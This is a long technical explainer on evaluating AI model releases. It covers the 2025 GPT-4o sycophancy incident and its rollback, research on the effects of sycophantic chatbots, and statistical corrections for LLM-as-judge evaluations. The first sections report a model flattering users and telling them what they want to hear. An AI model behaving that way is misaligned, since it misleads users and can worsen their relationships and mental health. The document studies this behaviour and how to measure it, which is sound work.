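Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Their account differs from OpenAI's on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some testers worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set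 up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Complaints began almost immediately after the release. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. Even an A/B test that measured sycophancy perfectly could have shown that the April version was worse than the March version without showing that the March version was acceptable.

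OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

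### A sound test of the wrong outcome

Nothing published about the A/B tests suggests that their randomisation failed. People probably did rate the new version more highly and use it more. OpenAI said the tests lacked "the right signals" to reveal sycophancy.

The shop could make the same mistake by judging its assistants on customers' immediate ratings. Suppose a candidate tells everyone with a late refund that the money is on its way, whether or not this is true. In 100 such conversations each, the candidate gets 80 thumbs-up and the baseline gets 60. Within a week, 50 of the candidate's customers write again because no money has arrived, compared with 30 of the baseline's. A randomised test would correctly find that the candidate raises approval by 20 percentage points, but the candidate is 20 points worse on the outcome the shop cares about, which is whether customers have to write again.

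No statistical correction to the ratings alone can fix this. If S is the thumbs-up and Y is the resolved problem, random assignment identifies E[S(candidate)] − E[S(baseline)], and the derivation doesn't involve Y. Adjusting for customers who leave several ratings, or for the number of measures tested, would only change the stated uncertainty about the 20-point gain in approval. Calibration could help only if the shop first recognised that repeat contacts matter and then measured them in at least some conversations.

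The A/B test may have been right about users' average preference despite the backlash. People who complain online are not a random sample of the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week, and an update can please most users while infuriating a minority. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour also discourage sycophancy, which gave it another reason to reverse the update. If honesty matters even to users who would prefer flattery, a release test needs to measure honesty directly.

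### Evidence on longer-run harm

OpenAI has acknowledged that the update raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It has not published an estimate of how much harm the update caused, and other evidence gives only a rough idea.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases don't measure the April update's effect, because that version was live for only a few days and there is no comparison group to show how many crises would have happened with a different model. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. This figure doesn't measure how many of those people the chatbot had made worse.

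A small A/B test would probably miss harms this rare. If a new version raised the share from 0.07% to 0.10%, a relative increase of over 40%, detecting the increase would require about 150,000 users per group by the formula above.

Experiments on sycophancy in general provide better causal evidence, but they did not test the April update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version in *Science* adds an experiment in which the advice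 had much the same influence whether people believed it came from an AI or a person.

The researchers told the sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other model to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from the other model's disapproving responses. The study also measured what people said they intended to do about the conflict, and many may not have followed through.

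Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral model as the main comparison and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant change in the time people spent with others.

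These results raise a problem for OpenAI's plan to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks, so a longer test of satisfaction with the chatbot might have favoured it even more. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic AI after trying all three styles. A longer test helps only if it measures something that flattery does not improve, such as how people get on with their friends. Predicting such outcomes from early data is a further problem.

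### What has happened since

OpenAI now measures sycophancy before and during live tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some improvement on similar measures was likely. The A/B figures are more relevant to a release decision because they come from real traffic, but they measure only the model's responses and not the effect on users.

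*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, found a more modest success. GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also tested GPT-5 through the developer interface, where results from early October reversed those of a similar test in mid-August, although the model's name had not changed. An estimated effect can therefore go out of date without an announced release.

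OpenAI still faces pressure to increase use. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show how the company weighs sycophancy against user retention when it decides what to release.

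## A pass/fail judge: how its errors shrink or reverse a comparison

Netflix used its pass/fail judge to filter explanations before members saw them. A team can also use such a judge to choose between two policies by comparing their pass rates on the same prompts. The judge's mistakes can shrink the measured gap or reverse its sign, depending on how they are distributed between the two policies.

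The online shop has built another candidate and replays stored messages through it and the baseline. A trained reviewer could decide whether each answer is correct, but reviewing thousands would take weeks, so a judge marks them pass or fail. The reviewer's verdict is the oracle label, though it doesn't show whether the customer's problem was solved. In truth, 70% of the baseline's answers and 66% of the candidate's are correct, so the effect of replacing the baseline is −4 percentage points.

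### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J also equals the pass rate among correct answers minus the pass rate among incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J because, unlike simple agreement, it does not depend on how many answers are correct. A judge that passed everything would agree with the reviewer on 70% of the baseline's answers, but its J would be 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points across 21 judges on one benchmark.

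The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both assistants. Its specificity is 0.8 for the baseline but only 0.6 for the candidate, whose wrong answers sound more convincing. With 1,000 answers from each, the counts are:

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 660 |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 630 | 594 |
| Incorrect answers | 300 | 340 |
| Incorrect answers that the judge passes | 60 | 136 |
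| All passes | 690 | 730 |

The judge reports pass rates of 0.69 and 0.73. The candidate seems to be 4 points ahead when it is really 4 points behind.

### How the gap shrinks or changes sign

Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the judged pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (1 − q₀) + Jθ.

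If both policies have the same error rates, 1 − q₀ cancels when we subtract one judged rate from the other:

p_candidate − p_baseline = J(θ_candidate − θ_baseline).

The judged gap then has the right sign but is too small. If the judge had caught 80% of the candidate's wrong answers too, it would have given the candidate a score of 0.662, and the gap would have been −0.028, or 0.7 times the true gap. Detecting this smaller gap takes about twice as many answers, but judged answers cost little to collect.

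Unequal error rates add a second term. Write Δq₁ and Δq₀ for the candidate's sensitivity and specificity minus the baseline's. Compared with a judge that applied the baseline's error rates to both, the real judge passes an extra share δ of the candidate's answers:

δ = θ_candidate Δq₁ − (1 − θ_candidate) Δq₀,

p_candidate − p_baseline = J_baseline(θ_candidate − θ_baseline) + δ.

In the example, δ is 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.068, and −0.028 + 0.068 gives the reported +0.040. The sign flips whenever δ has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude than J times that gap. Here, any specificity below about 0.72 for the candidate would have flipped the sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge just 3 points less sensitive to the new system's successes turns a real gain of 2 points into a measured loss of 0.25 points.

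Equal values of J do not rule this out. If the judge passed all of the candidate's correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones, J would be 0.7 for both assistants, but the judge would be more lenient towards the candidate, and the judged gap would be +7.2 points.

### Do real judges have unequal error rates?

Epidemiologists have long known that a diagnostic test can distort a comparison if its error rates differ between groups. There is now good evidence that AI judges' error rates differ between policies. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges assess patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 real software issues. Automated tests had already established which patches worked. The strictest judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of the patches that had failed the tests, depending on which agent wrote them. On the same issue, judges were more likely to pass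 a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent. The correlation between an agent's success rate and this leniency averaged 0.82, and Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different agent system.

This complicates testing an upgrade, because a better model may also make more plausible mistakes. Li used three judges to compare 20 pairs of successive versions, giving 60 comparisons. The judged gap was off by 3.8 points on average and tended to favour the newer version. It pointed the wrong way in 11 comparisons, although none of these reversals was statistically significant. A simulated judge that treated all agents alike on any given issue reversed about as many, so unequal errors may not have caused most of the reversals. Overconfidence was more common than significant reversal, since in eight comparisons the judge's interval indicated an improvement that the tests could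 not establish.

Changing only a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. Those rates are rough because there were only 48 responses per prompt. But on 300 matched cases, the scorer found a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while the reference rater found 2.3. The reference rater was itself a language model, so these results measure disagreement between two imperfect raters.

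### Two ways to correct the pass rate

Solving the equation for the judged pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J.

The shop would estimate q₁ and q₀ from answers that both the judge and the reviewer have assessed. With each assistant's own error rates, the correction recovers the truth:

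- Baseline: (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.70
- Candidate: (0.73 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.66

But the shop may have reviewed only the baseline's answers, since that assistant has been running for months. If it uses the baseline's error rates for both assistants, the candidate's corrected rate is (0.73 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.757 and the gap is +0.057, which is further from the true −0.04 than the raw +0.04. Using the same error rates for both divides the raw gap by J, which undoes the shrinking but also enlarges δ.

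Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need the error rates. The reviewer labels a random sample of a policy's answers, and the shop subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judged pass rate:

θ = p − average of (judge's verdict − reviewer's verdict), with pass = 1 and fail = 0.

In 1,000 baseline answers, the judge wrongly passes 60 and wrongly fails 70, so its average error is −0.01 and the corrected rate is 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70. In 1,000 candidate answers, it wrongly passes 136 and wrongly fails 66, so its average error is +0.07 and the corrected rate is 0.73 − 0.07 = 0.66. If the shop subtracted the baseline's average error from both rates, the correction would cancel out and leave the raw gap of +0.04.

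Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge passes the same share of correct answers, and the same share of incorrect ones, in the labelled set as in the answers it is scoring. The proportion of answers that are correct may differ between the two sets. PPI instead assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets. Apart from chance, this is guaranteed if the labelled set is a random sample of the policy's own answers, but it may not hold for a set assembled for another purpose.

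Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 assessing responses of which half were correct, and varied the share of correct responses in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but PPI did not. With 25% correct in the labelled set, the formulas above imply a PPI estimate of 0.40 instead of the true 0.50. However, the simulated judge's verdicts depended only on whether a response was correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length and style could break this assumption, and a new policy may well change both.

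### What the corrections cost in precision

Suppose the judge alone scores n answers, and the reviewer also labels m others, of which m₁ are correct and m₀ incorrect. The approximate variances are:

- Rogan–Gladen: [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²
- PPI: p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (p − θ)²]/m

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which multiplies the variance by 1/J². That is a factor of 4 when J is 0.5 and 25 when J is 0.2. With few labels, the estimate of J may be near zero, and the corrected rate can then take almost any value. PPI does not divide by J. PPI++, a refinement, starts with the reviewer's average on the labelled answers, then adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the other answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the λ that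 minimizes the estimate's variance, so it relies less on a poor judge.

The table applies these formulas to the shop. It assumes that the judge scores so many answers that n no longer matters, and that the reviewer labels a separate random sample for each assistant.

| Method | Standard error of the gap with 200 labels per assistant | Labels per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point gap |
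|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.3 points | about 3,870 |
| Reviewer's labels only | 4.7 points | about 2,130 |
| PPI | 4.0 points | about 1,600 |
| PPI++ | 3.7 points | about 1,320 |

The shop would do better to ignore the judge than to use Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues find that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before Rogan–Gladen can beat the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the labelled cases are a random sample, PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

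Both teams also checked interval coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels. The 95% intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except near the pass rate where wrong passes and wrong fails cancel. The Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 responses with about 20 to 200 labels and found that all the corrected methods had roughly the intended coverage. But with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

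Their test on real votes was harsher. Chen and colleagues took three Chatbot Arena match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with 414 to 494 human votes each. Two judges predicted the votes, and the researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the raw 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up. The corrected intervals were reliable but wide:

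| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost uninformative. Even PPI++ did not show which model people preferred, because the true win rates were close to 0.5, between 0.45 and 0.52. The usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

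A correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates, using 10% of the votes as labels. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw rates never gave the right order in 100 random splits, while the corrected rates did in 37. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the raw order was right 86 times and the corrected order only 46 times, because the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. With 40% of the votes as labels, the corrected order was right 75 times and the raw order 61 times.

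### Labels from only one policy

In the simulations by Lee and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the judge has the same error rates in labelled and unlabelled cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of using error rates from another model. In one set of simulations, the true gap was 5 points and J was fixed at 0.3 for the first model but rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. The bias of the shared Rogan–Gladen correction grew steadily as J rose, and at 0.6 the corrected gap had larger bias and worse coverage than the raw gap. PPI++ with labels from each model stayed fairly stable.

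Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge was given each model's reasoning without the final answer and classified whether the reasoning led to the right choice. The correct labels came from the answer key. A random third of the questions were used as labelled cases, and the shared correction used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were the baseline and Gemma an untested candidate. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

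| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw gap | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, the judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The raw gap had the wrong sign, and the shared correction more than doubled it. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the sign right, but it greatly overestimated the size of the gap. PPI++ relies heavily on the labelled answers when J is this low, so an unlucky sample of questions may explain the overestimate.

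The maths result is more worrying because the usual check did not clearly show a problem. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. A team could have taken this as a reason to use the same error rates for both models, and would then have concluded that Gemma was clearly worse when the two were practically tied. The set-up may exaggerate the judge's errors, since a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning. This would affect the size of J more than the lesson about using one value for both models.

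Li's coding agents show the same problem on a larger scale. Correcting each new version with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the estimated gap between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. For a typical agent, two of the three judges had a J of only about 0.2 to 0.25, so the correction multiplied any difference in error rates by four or five.

### When a raw gap is enough

A team that only wants to know which policy is better can use the raw gap uncorrected if J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for both policies, because the raw gap then has the right sign. The error rates can also differ, as long as the raw gap is larger than δ. Because δ is a weighted average of the differences in the two error rates, it cannot exceed the larger difference. If neither rate differs by more than 5 points, a raw gap of 8 points has the right sign, sampling error aside.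 The shop cannot tell which policy is better from its raw gap of 4 points, because the specificities differ by 20 points.

A team can learn such a limit only from similar past comparisons in which outputs from both policies were labelled. A small prompt edit may leave the judge's error rates almost unchanged, but Crayton's results show that a team can't safely assume this. Changing the model is riskier, especially if the judge comes from the same family as one of the candidates and favours its style. Li's judges ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, so they could separate strong agents from weak ones, but successive versions of an agent are usually much closer in quality.

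When a comparison is close, or the size of the gap matters, the team needs labelled responses from each policy. A few dozen are rarely enough. Crayton tried correcting one contrast with 48 labelled responses per prompt and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. Labelling both policies' answers to the same prompts is more efficient, because some prompts are hard for both and this variation cancels. The judge's verdicts then add less precision. When Li labelled both versions' patches on 80 issues, adding the verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

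## Calibrating a graded judge on 4,961 Arena prompts

Many judges grade answers on a scale, which gives more information than a pass or fail, but an average grade of 85 out of 100 doesn't show how often customers get their problems solved. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan use calibration to convert grades into expected outcomes, and they test the conversion on five policies whose values they already know.

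### Five policies and two graders

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 opening messages from English conversations on Chatbot Arena. They dropped 39 because they could not get the response probabilities that some of their methods use. Five policies answered the remaining 4,961.

| Policy | Model | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B | Be a helpful assistant |
| Clone | Llama 3.3 70B | Same as base, with a different random seed |
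| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | Same as base |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B | Imagine several possible answers and give the one that most improves the user's life |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B | Confuse and mislead the user |

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano and the oracle was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per rating. Both had the same instructions to rate each response from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. Landesberg and Narayan divided the ratings by 100. GPT-5 rated all nearly 25,000 responses, so its average rating for each policy serves as that policy's true value. Landesberg and Narayan then hid most of GPT-5's ratings and measured how well each method recovered the averages.

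The experiment compared 13 methods at five sample sizes, from 500 prompts to the full set, and with five shares of labelled responses, from 5% to 100%. Each combination had 50 random repeats, for a total of 16,250 runs. Three methods need only new responses from each policy. The other ten also use the base policy's logged responses, and none of them ranked the policies better than the best of the first three.

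### From grades to expected outcomes

The method starts with a random sample of the base policy's responses, which the oracle labels. Isotonic regression then finds the curve that fits the labels most closely without ever falling as the judge's score rises. It does this by averaging neighbouring labels that are in the wrong order, as in this invented example:

| Judge's score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
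|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's label | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Calibrated value | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The label falls as the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the fit replaces both labels with their average, 0.55. This doesn't change the total, so the last two rows have the same average, 0.62. For the same reason, the residuals of the responses used to fit the curve always average exactly zero.

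A curve based on the score alone gives the same value to every response with the same score. This is a serious limitation when the judge gives 0.85 to so many responses, especially if some of them got that score for being long. Landesberg and Narayan's preferred version therefore adds response length. A smooth regression predicts the oracle's label from the score and the length, and isotonic regression then converts the rank of that prediction into an expected label. A long answer can then get a lower value than a short one with the same score.

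Next, each policy answers the prompts afresh and the judge scores the answers. Averaging the calibrated values gives a first estimate of V(π). The method then adds the average residual from the labelled responses. With n scored responses and m labelled ones, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ f(Sᵢ, Xᵢ) + (1/m) Σⱼ [Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ, Xⱼ)],

where f₋ⱼ is a calibration fitted without the fifth of the prompts that includes response j. If the same responses supplied both the curve and the residuals, the second term would be zero by construction and would correct nothing. The formula is the PPI correction with a calibrated value in place of the raw verdict, so it belongs to what Chen and colleagues call surrogate-outcome approaches. It removes a policy's bias only if the labelled responses came from that policy. In the Arena experiment, the calibration labels came from the base policy alone.

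The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with replacement, refits the curve and recalculates the estimate. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Refitting is essential when labels are scarce. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the curve accounted for about 90% of the estimate's variance. Across eight combinations of sample size and label share, intervals that treated the curve as known contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, compared with 93% to 99% for the bootstrap. The current version of *CJE*, the method's software package, calculates intervals from a formula by default and offers the bootstrap as an option.

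### Why equal residuals are enough for a comparison

With ε for the residual, Y = f(S, X) + ε for every response. Averaging over the responses that a policy π would produce gives

V(π) = E_π[f(S, X)] + E_π[ε].

The calibrated average therefore misjudges the policy's value by exactly the mean residual. Subtracting the baseline's equation from the candidate's gives the effect:

V(candidate) − V(baseline) = (E_candidate[f] − E_baseline[f]) + (E_candidate[ε] − E_baseline[ε]).

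The last bracket is the error in the estimated effect. Both equations follow from the definition of a residual, so they hold for any judge and any calibration.

Suppose the shop's calibrated judge gives the baseline 0.66 and a candidate 0.70, an apparent gain of 4 points. The true effect depends on the residuals:

| Baseline's mean residual | Candidate's mean residual | True values | True effect |
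|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.66 and 0.70 | +4 points |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.61 and 0.65 | +4 points |
| 0 | −0.06 | 0.66 and 0.64 | −2 points |

With unequal residuals, the shop would choose the wrong assistant. With equal residuals of −0.05, it would choose the right one but overestimate how many problems that assistant solves. The overestimate matters if the shop has promised to keep human support unless the assistant succeeds at least 68% of the time.

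A judge can be equally accurate on two policies and still have different average residuals on them. If a pass/fail judge has the same error rates on both policies but their true pass rates differ, the raw gap between its scores is smaller than the true gap, so its average errors on the two policies differ.

### What the method assumes

Given the recorded information, the choice of which responses to label must not depend on the outcome. Random selection ensures this. Relying on ratings that customers volunteer does not, because people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. The *CJE* documentation warns that such ratings can reverse a comparison without any visible sign. Unequal selection can be corrected by weighting if the selection probabilities are known. For example, if an archive kept 80% of successes and 20% of failures, each success gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each failure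 a weight of 1/0.2 = 5.

The labels must also cover the range of scores that the candidate receives. Isotonic regression has no data beyond the lowest and highest labelled scores, so it extends the curve as a flat line. If the lowest labelled score is 0.6 and its calibrated value is 0.45, a terrible response with a score of 0.1 also gets 0.45. Landesberg and Narayan suggest not reporting a policy's value when more than 5% of its scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat there. They would still report rankings, and would collect new labels for responses with scores outside that range.

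Transport is the assumption that a calibration learned from the base policy has a mean residual of zero under the candidate. It can fail even if the prompts are identical, because the candidate may write in a style that the judge overrates. Surrogacy is a stronger condition: once we know the score and the background variables, knowing the policy doesn't help predict the outcome. Suppose the candidate's high-scoring answers succeed 10 percentage points less often than predicted and its low-scoring answers 10 points more often, with equal numbers of each. Surrogacy fails, but transport holds and the estimated value is correct. However, these errors cancel only because the two groups are the same size. If easier questions next quarter bring more high scores, the same calibration will overestimate the candidate's value.

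The last assumption is the bridge from the oracle to the real outcome. If Y* is what the team ultimately cares about, then

V*(π) = E_π[f] + E_π[Y − f] + E_π[Y* − Y].

Calibration and oracle labels provide information about only the first two terms. Landesberg and Narayan assume that Y and Y* have the same expected value for every prompt and response, and they treat the choice of oracle as a governance question outside their statistical framework. Comparing two policies requires only that the average gap between Y* and Y be the same for both. This weaker condition can still fail if one policy is more flattering and the oracle gives flattering responses higher scores.

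### Ranking changed little, but the values improved a lot

The table averages over all sample sizes and label shares. The coverage figures for the calibrated methods come from a corrected rerun reported in the *CJE* documentation.

| | Raw scores | Calibrated by score | Calibrated by score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Best of the five policies identified | 79.6% | 84.1% | 89.5% |
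| Typical error in a policy's value (root mean square) | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true value | 0% | 93.9% | 95.6% |

The raw scores already ranked the policies well, partly because four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy and are easy to order. If every method ordered those four correctly, accuracy on the other six pairs was about 85% for raw scores and 91% for the best calibrated version. One of the six compares the base policy with its clone, where any difference is due to chance.

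Adding response length produced most of the improvement in ranking but slightly increased the error in the values. Choosing the best policy is closer to a release decision than ordering all the pairs is, and the best version reduced wrong choices of the best policy from about one in five to one in ten.

Calibration improved the estimates of each policy's value more than it improved the ranking. Raw scores were typically off by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and their intervals never contained the true value. They still ranked the policies well, which suggests that most of the error was common to all the policies and cancelled in comparisons. Calibration would therefore greatly help a team deciding whether a policy is good enough. It would help a team choosing between two versions less than the coverage figures suggest, because those figures are for each policy's own value, not the difference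 between two policies.

The error and coverage figures also leave out the unhelpful policy, for which transport fails.

### Auditing the calibration

The team can test transport by paying for labels on some of the candidate's responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. The team calculates the residual for each labelled response and uses a t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero.

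The clone, premium and parallel-universe policies passed this audit. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the calibration overestimated its value by 31 points out of 100. This probably happened because the base policy seldom writes awful answers, so the calibration had few labels for low scores. The unhelpful policy still came last, so the ranking was unaffected. When a policy fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan recommend either recalibrating with that policy's own labels or evaluating it with the oracle alone.

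A policy designed to mislead people is an easy test for an audit. A more realistic candidate might have a bias of 2 or 3 points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 labels, the standard error of their mean is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 2.80 × 0.02 = 0.056. Smaller biases often escape:

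| Labels from the candidate | Bias detected 80% of the time | Chance of missing a bias of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.056 | 68% |
| 200 | 0.040 | 44% |
| 800 | 0.020 | 1% |

An audit with 100 labels can therefore pass even when the bias is larger than most of the improvements a team hopes to find. Because Landesberg and Narayan were auditing four policies at once, they declared a failure only when the p-value was below 0.0125, instead of 0.05. This raises the smallest bias that 100 labels can reliably detect from 0.056 to 0.067. The adjustment protects against false alarms, but missing a real bias is usually the more serious mistake in an audit.

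To show that a calibration is good enough, the team would have to presume the bias is too large until the data show that it lies within a tolerable range. For a range of ±0.02, an 80% chance of showing this would require about 860 labels, even if the true bias were zero. The current software at least allows an audit to end as "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail".

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, reach a similar conclusion about moving a calibration between tasks, such as from maths to summarisation. They prove that the typical size of a calibration's errors at individual scores is at least the size of its mean residual. A large mean residual therefore proves that the calibration is poor, but the errors at individual scores can still be large when the mean residual is zero. In 1,176 transfers with 13 judges, their formal test for failed transfers had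 a power of only 13% even with 1,024 labels, so a transfer that the test doesn't reject may still have failed.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a good calibration for a new task from scores alone. Two sets of answers could receive identical scores even though 75% of one set and 25% of the other are correct. A method that sees only the scores would have to predict the same accuracy for both, and would be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

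### Using the labels to correct instead of test

A team that has 100 random labels from the candidate can do better than a pass/fail audit by adding their average residual to the candidate's calibrated value. This removes the bias on average, whatever its size. The corrected value has a standard error of at least 0.02, so its interval extends about 4 points either way. That is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty that remains with 100 labels, which a narrow interval reported after a passed audit would understate.

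*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) supports this approach. It points out that a randomised audit gives an unbiased estimate without a correct model of the judge's errors, as long as the audit selects cases independently with known probabilities, no prediction uses the label of the case it predicts, and the human labels are valid. Adding judges cannot replace the missing labels without further assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

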